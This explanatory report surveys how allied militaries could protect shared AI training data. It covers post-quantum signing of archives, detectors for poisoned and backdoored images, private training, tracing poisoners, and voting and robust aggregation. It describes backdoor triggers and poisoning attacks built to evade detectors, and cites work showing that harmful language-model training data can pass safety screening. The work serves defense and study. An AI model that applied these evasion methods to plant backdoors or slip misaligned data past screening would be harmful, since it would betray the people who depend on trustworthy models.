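On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the signature algorithm ML-DSA, which relies on lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). The attack beats earlier methods only on problems much larger than those in the ML-DSA standard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that it falls far short of breaking ML-DSA as used today, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that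 Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but that the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type ML-DSA uses. The attack does not affect SLH-DSA, a signature algorithm based on hash functions, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

In a more worrying joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA and rely on different mathematics. Both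 companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. NSA had warned earlier that week of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so an alliance cannot tell from the statement whether its own signatures are at risk. That uncertainty is a strong reason to use post-quantum signatures for new deliveries now, and the lattice result is a reason not to rely on only one of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace each scheme quickly. In the five-member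 illustration, a member could sign each list with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and the curator could require both signatures to be valid, so a forger would have to break both schemes. The second signature would add at most tens of kilobytes to a delivery of 20,000 images.

Allies are unlikely to switch to quantum-resistant signatures at the same time. New commercial equipment for American national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, while British guidance allows until 2035 to complete the transition. As long as the curator accepts old signatures from any member, an attacker who can forge them can impersonate that member.

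### What to do with an old archive

*Digitally signed documents in the quantum era*, an article by CENSUS, a security firm that sells an alternative, argues against protecting existing data by having each member sign its old deliveries again with a new algorithm. A new signature proves only that somebody signed the files on the new date, not who signed them originally or when. In an alliance, each member would also have to confirm that its old files were unchanged, and a member that had not kept its own copies would be vouching for the curator's. A member that now regretted a delivery could refuse to sign it again.

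CENSUS recommends preserving the old signatures instead. In the five-member illustration, the curator would check all the members' signatures while the old algorithms were still trustworthy, and collect the certificates and the evidence that nobody had revoked them. The curator would then build a hash tree over the images, lists, signatures and certificates, and obtain a single timestamp for the root, signed with a quantum-resistant algorithm. Someone who later learned to forge the old signatures could not produce a forgery with a timestamp from before the old algorithms were broken.

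The timestamp will also need renewing, and Gondrom and colleagues describe two ways to do it. If the signature algorithm behind the timestamp is weakening, the curator hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one that covers it. This is quick because nobody has to open the images. If the hash function used in the tree is weakening, someone has to read every image again and build a new tree with a stronger function. Otherwise an attacker might be able to craft a poisoned image with the same hash as a genuine one. Members that store their own images would each have to do this rehashing themselves.

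Processing 100,000 images would take little computing. CENSUS predicts that most of the trouble will come from old archives that mix signature formats, lack some of the certificates, or depend on revocation services that have since closed. The curator also has to obtain the timestamp before the old algorithm fails, and nobody can say exactly when that will happen. A later timestamp would prove only that the signatures existed on a date when an attacker could already have forged them.

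## Checking data that allies keep secret

A valid signature shows which member sent a batch of images, but the batch may still contain tanks labelled as trucks. To find them, somebody has to examine the data. The curator can look for records that don't fit with the rest, compare the batch with a small collection it trusts, or train a model with the batch and see whether the model improves.

### Records that do not fit

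Outlier detection relies on poisoned records looking unusual. In one version that Hershkovitz describes, a program finds the records most similar to each image and flags the image if their labels differ from its own. It would flag a photograph of a tank labelled "truck" because many similar images would be correctly labelled "tank". Such checks take little computing power and work well against crude attacks.

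Filters work badly against retouched images of trucks with correct labels, because an attacker can make these images look statistically normal. A strict filter also throws out genuine but rare records. If the pool contains 40 pictures of a certain missile launcher among 100,000 images, the filter may treat all 40 as mistakes.

Newer detectors examine each picture's features, the internal values a model computes before producing its answer. The curator first trains a model on the suspect pool. If the pool contains a backdoor, the model will probably learn it, and the trigger may then strongly affect the features even if it covers only a few pixels.

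### Comparison with trusted data

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 trusted images for each label. For every suspect image, their program finds the weighted mix of trusted images with the same label that best reproduces its features, then subtracts the mix:

remainder = h − Σ α_j · h_j, where every α_j ≥ 0 and Σ α_j = 1

Here h stands for the suspect image's features, h_j for the features of trusted image j, and α_j for that image's weight in the mix. The remainder is the part of h that the mix of trusted images' features doesn't reproduce.

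An unpoisoned image may also have a large remainder, since 30 pictures can't cover every angle and season. The program therefore looks for a remainder shared by many images with the same label. In the five-member illustration, the white square would push the remainders of all 250 marked tanks in roughly the same direction. If one label has a much stronger shared shift than the others, the program flags the images with that label that lie furthest in the direction of the shift.

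*RPP* uses trusted data to set a threshold. Its program adds random noise to a picture and measures how far the model's output probabilities move:

ΔP(x) = average over noise ε of the largest change |p_y(x) − p_y(x + ε)| for any label y

Noise usually shifts the model's answer to an ordinary picture, but tends to shift it less when the picture contains a trigger. The curator measures this shift, ΔP, for 100 trusted images and flags any suspect image whose ΔP is at or below their 5th percentile. In theory, this limits false alarms to about 6% if the trusted images resemble the honest ones in the pool. In the experiments, the rate was often higher, reaching 25% for some attacks.

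An alliance may struggle to assemble a trusted collection of pictures. Its members could photograph their own vehicles together, but not the enemy's. If one member supplies the trusted pictures, the others rely on that member to define what normal data looks like.

### Whether the model improves

Testing whether a batch improves the model can miss a backdoor, although it seems more direct because improvement is why allies share data. Backdoors barely affect accuracy on ordinary images, and in one test in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* accuracy even rose very slightly. A member that sends 19,750 good images with 250 poisoned ones may well improve the model considerably.

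### Rules for accepting a partner's data

Verma and colleagues turn these ideas into rules that a curator's software could apply automatically. Quality of information measures how close a dataset I is to the ground truth G:

QoI(I) = Δ(I, G)

Value of information measures how far a new dataset J would change the decisions for a task A that already uses I:

VoI(J | I, A) = δ(a(J + I), a(I))

Here a(I) is the model trained on I, and Δ and δ are distance measures. The main rule accepts data only if quality and value both exceed set thresholds. Taken literally, a large Δ means poor quality, so the curator would have to turn it into a score that rises as the distance falls. An alternative rule accepts data with a given label if the source's trust score is high enough.

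Neither formula is easy to apply. A curator that knew the ground truth wouldn't need the data, so Verma and colleagues estimate quality from other signs, such as how consistent the new data are with data the curator has already accepted, how balanced the classes are, and how many independent records the batch adds. The formula for value measures how much the model changes, whether for better or worse, but Verma and colleagues describe value as usefulness, such as better precision or recall. A curator would need good test images to measure usefulness.

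Suppose one member sends honest images from a desert that nobody else has photographed, and another sends ordinary images along with 250 marked tanks.

| Rule (illustration) | Honest desert images | Ordinary images with 250 marked tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, judged by consistency with accepted data | Low, because they look unlike the pool | High, because nearly all of them match the pool |
| Value, judged by accuracy on test images | High if the test includes deserts, otherwise low | Fairly high, because of the 19,750 good images |
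| Quality and value together | Probably rejected | Probably accepted |
| Trust score | Accepted if the curator trusts the member | Accepted if the curator trusts the member |

The combined rule is likely to be wrong in both cases. The trust rule would accept the desert images, but it depends on the member's reputation, so an intruder who takes over a trusted member benefits from that member's score. Also, when consistency is judged against accepted data, poisoned images that get in first may make honest images that contradict them look inconsistent.

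### How well current screening works

Yang and colleagues compared their detector with eight others on three standard datasets of small images, using up to twelve backdoor attacks. The figures below are averages over the attacks.

| Collection | Poison found by SCR | Honest images SCR flagged | Poison found by the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 40% to 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 37% to 69% |
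| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.2% | 33% to 87% |

The older detectors' average false alarm rates ranged from zero to 20%. On every collection, each detector found less than 80% of the poison in at least one attack. A detector called Confusion Training, for example, caught all the poisoned images in four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and none in two others. A curator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which of these results will apply.

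Hershkovitz wrote in April 2026 that many leading detectors do little better than chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. SCR is a clear advance, since it found at least 98.7% of the poison in every test with a share that small. But it assumes that the attacker targets a single label, and its designers chose the attacks used in the tests.

Even a good detector can flag more honest images than poisoned ones. At SCR's average rates on CIFAR-10, a curator screening the illustrative pool of 100,000 images would catch 249 of the 250 poisoned ones and flag about 2,000 honest ones, so about one flagged image in nine would be poisoned. Most of the flagged honest images would probably show the same type of vehicle, because SCR removes images only from labels it identifies as suspicious.

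Unlike a military pool, the standard collections also have about the same number of images for every label. *RPP* tested thirteen methods on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the most common label had either twice or 100 times as many images as the rare ones. Here are the results for three of the methods, averaged over its ten attacks.

| Method | Poison found, 2 to 1 | False alarms, 2 to 1 | Poison found, 100 to 1 | False alarms, 100 to 1 |
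|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RPP*'s own | 91% | 11% | 71% | 13% |
| IBD-PSC | 87% | 13% | 63% | 19% |
| Confusion Training | 75% | 13% | 4% | 6% |

Many detectors estimate what is normal for each label, and a few dozen pictures of a rare vehicle are too few for a reliable estimate. Attackers can also adapt to a known detector. When the attacker used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate, *RPP*'s method found 99.7% of the poison in a balanced collection, but only 46.5% when the imbalance was 200 to 1. The detector for medical images in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) raised false alarms on clean data in some runs, and the paper didn't test it against poison designed to evade it.

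Results for other kinds of data vary just as widely. On 19 poisoned collections of captioned images, the filter in *TraceGuard* (2026) found 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean records. Three other filters found 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poison.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested text filters on poison hidden in training data that was presented as a way to raise a model's test scores. One filter flagged text that was hard for a language model to predict. With false alarms capped at 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none of those whose trigger was based on meaning. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. A filter that removed unusually predictable text might have worked better, but a curator would need to know in advance whether the poisoned text was more or less predictable than the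 clean text.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues likewise found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### Why secrecy hides poison

All these detectors need to examine the records, and SCR needs full access to them. Allies often choose a training method to prevent such access. Federated learning lets each ally train on its own images without sharing them. Secure multi-party computation goes further and lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing any party's input.

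A simple version works by splitting numbers. Suppose a member wants to add the number 7 to a secret total, and everyone agrees to keep only the last two digits of any sum. The member sends 52, 81 and 74 to three separate servers. These add up to 207, which counts as 7, but each number looks random on its own. Every member does the same, and each server adds up what it receives. The three subtotals together give the correct total without revealing anyone's number. Training a model also requires multiplication, for which the servers have to exchange messages, and this is the main reason private training is slow.

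Protected hardware is a third way to keep data secret. A processor decrypts the data only inside a sealed area and signs a statement of which program it ran there. Members can then confirm that the processor ran the agreed training program.

The stronger versions of these methods can guarantee that every party carried out the agreed computation, but they guarantee nothing about the inputs. If a member submits a picture of a tank labelled "truck", the servers will train on it as agreed, and nobody else will be able to look at the picture. Rose and colleagues argue that private training makes the risk of poisoning worse because it rules out the usual ways of cleaning data.

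A curator could in principle run a detector inside the secure computation, but it would be slow. Ordinary software saves time by setting aside records that look harmless. In a secure computation, setting records aside would reveal which ones looked suspicious, so the servers have to process all of them in every round.

### Testing hidden data

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) lets members test statistics of one another's data without seeing the records. Earlier systems mostly used range checks, which reject impossible values such as a negative age. HOLMES can also test averages, variances and whole distributions. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else.

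The members lock in their data cryptographically before they disclose which tests they want, so that nobody can alter a dataset to pass. A consistency check confirms that the locked data are the data that will go into training. Each member then proves to all the others that it has calculated its statistics correctly, and a short multi-party computation handles any test that covers several members' data. The protocol is secure even if all but one of the members collude.

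Chang and colleagues ran the tests on a bank's marketing records, with two parties holding 41,188 records each. The full set took 29 seconds, including 22 seconds to check the combined distribution of age, job, marital status and education. With ten parties and 100,000 records each, a test of that type took about nine minutes, compared with 25 hours for ordinary multi-party computation. This is fast enough for an alliance to run the tests before every training session.

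The tests are worse at catching small attacks. In a simulation, the researchers corrupted one party's numbers by moving randomly chosen values up or down by 1, the smallest possible change. The dataset failed the tests of whole distributions once about 5% of it was corrupt, the tests of averages at about 10%, and the test of variance at about 13%. The 250 marked tanks are 1.25% of a member's images. Relabelling them as trucks would raise the share of trucks by 1.25 percentage points, but nobody knows what the right share is.

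Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol gives no formal guarantee against poison that closely resembles honest data. The protocol also does not specify which tests to run. If the members test whether their datasets are similar, the dataset with desert images may fail.

Every test also reveals whether the data passed. A member could ask whether at least 10% of an ally's images show a certain missile launcher, then 11%, and so on until it learns the actual percentage. Chang and colleagues suggest agreeing on a list of permitted tests or limiting how many a member can request.

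Members can also privately measure how much each of them improves the model. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) does this with the Shapley value, which averages the improvement a member brings to every possible group of the others (16 groups in a five-member alliance, including the empty one). The paper's two-server design is 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as its simpler one-server design, with little loss of accuracy. These scores could help expose a member that contributes nothing useful, but a member that hides a backdoor among good images would score well.

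### Tracing a bad prediction

If poisoned data gets past all these checks, the alliance may discover it only when the model makes a serious mistake. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to find out whose data caused such a mistake without revealing anyone's records.

UTrace compares gradients. The gradient of a training record shows how the weights would have to change for the model to fit that record better. Suppose the model has called a marked tank a truck. UTrace calculates the gradient that would make the model more confident in this wrong answer, then looks for training records that pushed the weights the same way. The score of a training record z for a bad prediction ẑ is

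score(z, ẑ) = Σ_t η_t · cos(g_t(z), g_t(ẑ))

where g_t is the gradient at checkpoint t, a moment in training at which the system saved its state, and η_t is the learning rate at that point. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

UTrace averages only each member's highest scores, typically the top 32, because 250 poisoned images would barely change an average that also included 19,750 honest ones. It ranks the members by the average of their top scores and flags those above a threshold as poisoners.

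In the main experiments, Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. They set the threshold so that an ordinary mistake would cause a false accusation against an owner only 0.1% of the time. They compared UTrace with an older approach, which makes the model approximately forget each owner's data in turn and checks whether the mistake goes away. The table gives the share of malicious owners that each method accused.

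| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Forgetting, one malicious owner | Forgetting, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| One chosen picture, correct labels | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

UTrace is very good at tracing the white-square attack, in which the labels are wrong, but poor at tracing attacks that keep the labels correct, especially when several owners carry out the attack together. In some of these cases, its ranking of owners is more useful than its accusations. For the attack on one chosen picture, the top-ranked owner was always malicious, even when no owner's score passed the threshold for an accusation.

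The forgetting method did better against a single owner in two of the harder attacks, but it fails when two owners hold copies of the same poison. Forgetting either owner's data leaves the other copy in place, so the mistake remains and both owners look innocent. This could happen in an alliance without any conspiracy, for instance if two members bought images from the same vendor. UTrace scores each record separately, so copies don't affect the result. Rose and colleagues also built an attack with noisy labels that exploited weaknesses in the forgetting method. In that attack, the forgetting method identified the one malicious owner 0.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for UTrace.

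Tracing takes considerable time. Preparing the records took 374 hours when the servers were trusted to follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours, or 57 days, with protection against servers that violate it. Rose and colleagues describe this as a fraction of what the private training itself requires. Each trace then took less than four minutes on a local network. On a simulated long-distance connection, which is closer to what allies in different countries would have, each took from 1.75 hours to a little over six hours.

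### Retraining or forgetting

Once the alliance knows which data are bad, it can remove them and train a new model from scratch. Yang and colleagues tested this with the images that SCR had flagged. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after retraining was 0.5%, compared with 94% after removing the same number of images at random. Accuracy on the attacker's target label was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% after removing exactly the poisoned images, so the false alarms did some harm.

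Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular records from a finished model without full retraining. Exact methods still retrain, but only on portions of the clean data. Approximate methods adjust the weights in roughly the opposite direction to the original training. Hershkovitz judges that both kinds often leave some of the poison's effect, particularly in large models, and that full retraining on verified clean data is the most reliable remedy. Rose and colleagues found that approximate unlearning can give very different results from training without the data.

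Retraining is therefore the safer choice for a model that selects targets, and unlearning makes more sense as a stopgap. Investigators can use the misclassified picture to help check either remedy, because it probably contains the trigger. They can paste the suspected mark onto pictures of other tanks and see whether the new model still labels them as trucks.

In a private system, retraining is harder to arrange. UTrace identifies a member but keeps the scores of individual records secret, so the curator may have to drop all 20,000 of that member's images to remove the 250 poisoned ones. The other members have to supply their data again, and some may have deleted it, perhaps because privacy law required it. If another member holds a copy of the same poison, the new model may learn the same backdoor. Any drones already carrying the old model will keep it until somebody updates them.

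### Accusing an ally

A high score in UTrace shows that some of a member's records pushed the model towards a particular error. But the score would be the same whether the member planted the records, an intruder did, or the member made an honest mistake.

False accusations are probably more likely in an alliance than in the experiments, where every owner had a similar mixture of images. If only one member has photographed vehicles in the desert, an innocent mistake about a desert tank will tend to be traced to that member, because nobody else's images are as relevant. Even at the experimental rate of 0.1%, an alliance of five that traced 1,000 ordinary mistakes would make about five false accusations.

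Someone could also frame an innocent member. UTrace assumes that whoever reports a bad prediction is honest, and Rose and colleagues warn that a malicious user could submit one designed to incriminate a particular owner. They suggest cryptographic commitments as a protection. An enemy could also break into one member's labelling system, poison that member's data and let the alliance find it. The resulting quarrel among the allies might help the enemy more than the backdoor would. Hershkovitz notes that states hire criminals and contractors to make their operations deniable, and that even the suspicion of poisoning can lead commanders to slow down or abandon their AI systems.

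To establish intent, investigators would need access logs, records of payments to contractors, messages between staff, or signed records of who applied a label. Most of this evidence belongs to the accused member. An innocent ally has good reason to search its own systems, but it may refuse to let the others in because the same files could reveal military secrets, and a guilty ally could give the same reason.

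## Limiting what one contributor can do to the model

An alliance can limit the harm from poisoned data in advance by combining its members' contributions so that each has only a bounded effect on the finished model. It can do this even if it cannot tell who poisoned the data or whether they meant to, and the curator doesn't have to find the poisoned images or accuse anyone.

Nearly all such methods need an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the contributors are corrupted, so an alliance of five can tolerate at most two corrupted members. Suppose three members label a certain tank as a truck and the other two label it as a tank. The curator sees two groups that each agree internally. Without outside evidence, such as trusted images, it can only side with the larger group.

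*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that breaking into several well-defended organisations at once is extremely difficult. Five defence ministries facing hackers can therefore reasonably assume an honest majority, although that assumption is less safe if three of them share a vendor.

### Why the curator should keep members' data apart

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that learning can succeed when fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, provided the learner knows which source each record came from. The result holds even if the attacker sees all the data, knows the learning method and can change the corrupted sources' records in any way.

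The proof uses a filter that compares every pair of datasets. The distance between datasets S_i and S_j is

d(S_i, S_j) = the largest value of |error of h on S_i − error of h on S_j| for any model h

If two honest members sample the same kind of scene, any model should make about as many errors on one dataset as on the other, so the distance between the datasets is small. The filter accepts a dataset if it is close to at least half of the others. Since corrupted members are a minority, every accepted dataset must be close to at least one honest one. An accepted dataset that is corrupted can therefore do little damage to the model's overall accuracy. The learner then merges the accepted datasets and trains on them as usual.

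With k honest members, m records from each member and a corrupted share α, the error above that of the best possible model is roughly

1/√(k·m) + α/√m

Both terms shrink towards zero as the members collect more records.

Merging all members' data before training removes this guarantee. Konstantinov and colleagues show that for any training method that starts from a merged pool, however robust, there are learning problems on which the attacker has a more than 1 in 20 chance of keeping the error above α/(8(1 − α)), where α is the fraction of members that are corrupted. This bound is 3.1% when one member in five is corrupted and 8.3% when two in five are. More data does not lower the bound, even when a perfect model exists.

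The attacker has the same powers whether the data is merged or tracked by contributor, so the difference comes from what the curator knows. Suppose four members each send 1,000 correctly labelled pictures of a certain tank, and a fifth sends 4,000 pictures of it labelled "truck". If the pictures are merged, the curator sees 4,000 labels of each kind and cannot tell which are right. If the curator knows who sent each picture, it sees that four members agree and one doesn't.

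Adding members does not make up for having too few records from each. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if a fixed share α of members is corrupted and each member contributes m records, then on some problems the error cannot reliably fall below a level proportional to α/m, however many members join.

They also conclude that honest members gain from joining if the corrupted share is reasonably small, but their guarantee is too weak to establish this for an alliance of five with one corrupted member. If error falls with the square root of the number of records, and logarithmic factors are ignored, the theorem's constants give an honest member training alone on m records a bound proportional to 2/√m. For five members with one corrupted, the bound is 2/√(4m) + 6 × 0.2/√m, or 2.2/√m, which is slightly worse. For ten members with one corrupted, it is about 1.3/√m. These are worst-case limits,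 so an alliance of five may still gain in practice.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the theorem limits errors only on ordinary pictures, without the white square. Replacing 250 of a member's 20,000 images changes any model's error on that dataset by at most 1.25 percentage points, so the filter would probably still accept the member's data for training, including the marked tank images.

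### One model per member, and a vote

A stricter approach keeps the members' data apart even during training. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) first measured what happens without this separation, when secure multi-party computation is used to train one model on everyone's hidden data. They divided images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 among 20 owners. One owner added 100 images of a 1 with a white pixel in the corner, labelled as 7. The model classified every marked 1 in the test as a 7.

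With one corrupted owner, targeted attacks, which use no mark, succeeded at least 83% of the time.

In SafeNet, each owner sets aside a tenth of its data for testing and trains a model on the rest. It then sends the model and the test data to the servers in secret-shared form. The servers check every model against the combined test data and drop any whose accuracy is below an agreed threshold. To classify a new picture, they run all the remaining models and return the most common answer. A corrupted owner can submit any model, including one with a perfect backdoor, but that model gets only one vote.

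The table shows attack success rates with one corrupted owner. Pictures are "easy" if a separate model classified them with high confidence and "hard" if it classified them with low confidence.

| Task | Attack | One model on everyone's data | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, 20 owners | Backdoor | 100% | 4% |
| Ten digits, 20 owners | Targeted, easy pictures | 83% | 1% |
| Ten digits, 20 owners | Targeted, hard pictures | 90% | 10% |
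| Clothing, 10 owners | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Clothing, 10 owners | Targeted, easy pictures | 100% | 0% |
| Clothing, 10 owners | Targeted, hard pictures | 100% | 32% |

The backdoor never worked on the two-digit task, even when nine of the 20 owners were corrupted. The vote is weakest on hard pictures because the uncorrupted models give different answers, so an attacker has fewer votes to overturn.

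The size of the majority also shows how far to trust each answer. If the leading answer has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂, the result would be the same even if an attacker controlled any

t = (c₁ − c₂)/2, rounded up, minus 1

of the models. In an alliance of five, a unanimous answer is safe against two corrupted members and a 4–1 answer against one. A 3–2 answer has no protection.

### What the vote costs

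Each model in the vote learns from only one owner's data, so some loss of accuracy is likely. In these experiments it was small.

| Data | One owner's model | Vote | One model on everyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, 20 owners | 80.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Clothing, 10 owners | 71.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 owners | 54.0% | 62.8% | 65% |

Keeping the data separate therefore lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and the vote was far more accurate than an owner working alone. But protection is harder to guarantee on a difficult task. On CIFAR-10, the vote was correct and safe against any one corrupted owner for 51.9% of pictures, and against any two for 39.8%.

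SafeNet makes private training much faster and reduces communication, since the owners do most of the work on their own computers. For one clothing model, training on the servers was 39 times as fast and used 1/36 as much communication. Answering takes longer, 26 milliseconds per picture instead of 3.5, because the servers have to run every model.

If all the owners adapt the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the shared part once, which removes most of the delay. However, the vote then offers no protection against a backdoor in that public model.

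Chaudhari and colleagues' guarantee has conditions. The honest models must make independent errors, and with m owners and an error rate of at most p, the number of corrupted owners must be below

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

With five members, this allows two to be corrupted if the honest models err 5% of the time, but only one if they err 25% of the time.

SafeNet also requires the owners' data to be fairly similar. When Chaudhari and colleagues gave the owners very different mixtures of clothing, the models' average accuracy on the combined test data fell to 17% and the protection failed. They recommend against using SafeNet in such cases. The owners can recognise these cases early because the accuracy check comes before anyone relies on the vote.

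### Working out the vote for five members

Suppose each honest member's model misidentifies 5% of tanks, always as trucks. The corrupted members' models always answer "truck". The vote fails when at least three of the five models are wrong.

If no member is corrupted, three models have to fail on the same picture for the result to be wrong. With two corrupted members, a mistake by one of the three honest models is enough, and the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

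The table compares independent errors with two kinds of correlated error. In the middle column, every honest model fails on the same 2% of tanks, perhaps because those tanks are under netting that no member has photographed, and the remaining errors are independent. In the last column, the honest models all fail on exactly the same 5% of tanks.

| Corrupted members (illustration) | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
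|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.0% | 5% |
| One | 1.4% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Two | 14.3% | 10.7% | 5% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When all the models are honest, partly shared errors make the vote fail about 17 times as often as independent errors do. If the errors are fully shared, five models are no better than one. With two corrupted members, shared errors make the vote fail less often, because the honest models' mistakes are concentrated on fewer pictures.

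With two corrupted members and independent errors, the vote fails more often than a single honest model, which fails 5% of the time. A member that trusts its own model might therefore prefer it to the vote on the targets it knows best. But if the corrupted models contain a backdoor, the vote's higher failure rate applies only to marked tanks.

### Combining model updates

A small drone may not be able to run five models on every picture. Federated learning produces a single model instead, and when the curator combines the members' updates, it can limit each member's influence with rules known as robust aggregation.

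Suppose that in one round of training, four honest members propose to change a certain weight by 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average is 0.9. The fifth member is corrupted, and the curator can choose among four rules:

- The plain average counts every value equally.
- The median takes the middle value.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- Krum picks the member whose update is closest to its nearest neighbours, here the nearest two.

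| The fifth member sends (illustration) | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.72 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.0 |

All three robust rules defeat the crude attack. But when the corrupted member sends 0.7, which lies within the honest range, the median and trimmed mean both shift slightly. The attacker can repeat this for every weight in every round.

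The median and trimmed mean treat each weight separately, while Krum compares whole updates. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates. *FedGreed* (2025) points out that both versions of Krum must be given the maximum number of corrupted contributors in advance, which an alliance can only guess.

The 0.6 in the example came from an honest member, yet in the first row the trimmed mean discarded it along with the 20.

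### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Recent experiments show how much damage a carefully chosen update can do. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among ten contributors, three of them corrupted. In one attack, the corrupted contributors sent large random updates, and in another they sent updates within the spread of the honest contributors' updates. The table shows the finished model's accuracy. Random guessing would score 10%.

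| Rule | Large random updates | Updates within the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Median | 71.3% | 49.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 9.6% | 59.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 72.6% | 38.7% |
| FedTether | 72.4% | 68.5% |

All three standard robust rules did worse than plain averaging against the subtle attack. Al-Masri explains that honest contributors with different data send very different updates, so a rule that discounts distant updates loses much of what those contributors learned. Al-Masri calls this loss of accuracy the robustness tax.

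FedTether, Al-Masri's own rule, measures each update's distance from the median and reduces the influence of clear outliers only. If there are none, it takes the ordinary average weighted by the amount of data. It did well against both attacks, but Al-Masri did not test it against attackers who cooperate or who design their updates to beat it.

Attackers who know the rule can design updates that get past it. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, simulated 100 contributors, with ten taking part in each round and three of those ten corrupted. A crude backdoor worked on 7.9% of marked pictures under Krum and 5.4% under Multi-Krum. When the attackers made their updates resemble honest ones, which they could do without seeing anyone else's, success rose to 100% and 99.7%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 91%.

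Mouri and colleagues found that attackers can succeed without communicating with one another or knowing the rule used to combine contributors' updates. In one test on CIFAR-10, ten of 50 contributors were corrupted. The model's accuracy without an attack was between 80% and 83%. The attack cut it by 26 percentage points under the median, 51 under the trimmed mean, 22 under Multi-Krum, and 9 under FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed from a small trusted dataset.

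Mouri and colleagues object that holding data on the server goes against the purpose of federated learning. That objection is weaker in an alliance because members could agree to share a small reference collection. But trusted pictures of enemy vehicles would still be hard to find.

Larger models may be more vulnerable. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes HIDRA, an attack on practical versions of some of the stronger robust rules. The distortion grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights could be distorted ten times as much. No rule can remove the danger entirely, because the multi-party poisoning theorem shows that even plausible contributions can do some harm.

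### Few members, unequal contributions

Researchers usually test robust aggregation on dozens of contributors with equal amounts of data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested it on groups closer in size to an alliance, using real medical records from four hospitals for heart disease, six regions for breast cancer and six centres for skin lesions.

Some rules need more members than a small alliance has. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 contributors to tolerate f corrupted ones, so an alliance of five can use it against one corrupted member but not two. If one of the five leaves, Krum can't tolerate even one. Bulyan, a stricter rule, needs 4f + 3 contributors, or seven to tolerate one corrupted member. To tolerate two corrupted members out of five, the trimmed mean has to drop the two highest and two lowest values, which leaves only the median.

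Unequal contributions cause a different problem. Engineers often give larger contributors more weight because more data usually produces a better update. But in a median weighted by size, a centre with more than half the weight always supplies the middle value. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images, so the shared model followed that centre and the other five had almost no influence, even when all six were honest.

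If one ally in the five-member illustration supplied 60,000 of the 100,000 images and the others 10,000 each, a weighted median would return that ally's update unchanged in every round. Malkani assumes that hospitals report their dataset sizes truthfully, and warns that a corrupted hospital could gain influence by exaggerating.

Malkani also separated two harms that most studies combine. When a large member attacks, the others lose its honest data and also suffer from its bad updates. Malkani measured the loss of honest data by retraining each model without that member. The table shows the results when the largest skin centre attacked, in percentage points of accuracy averaged across lesion types.

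| Rule | Lost with the centre's honest data | Lost to the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median, equal weights | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted by size | 11.4 | 25.1 |
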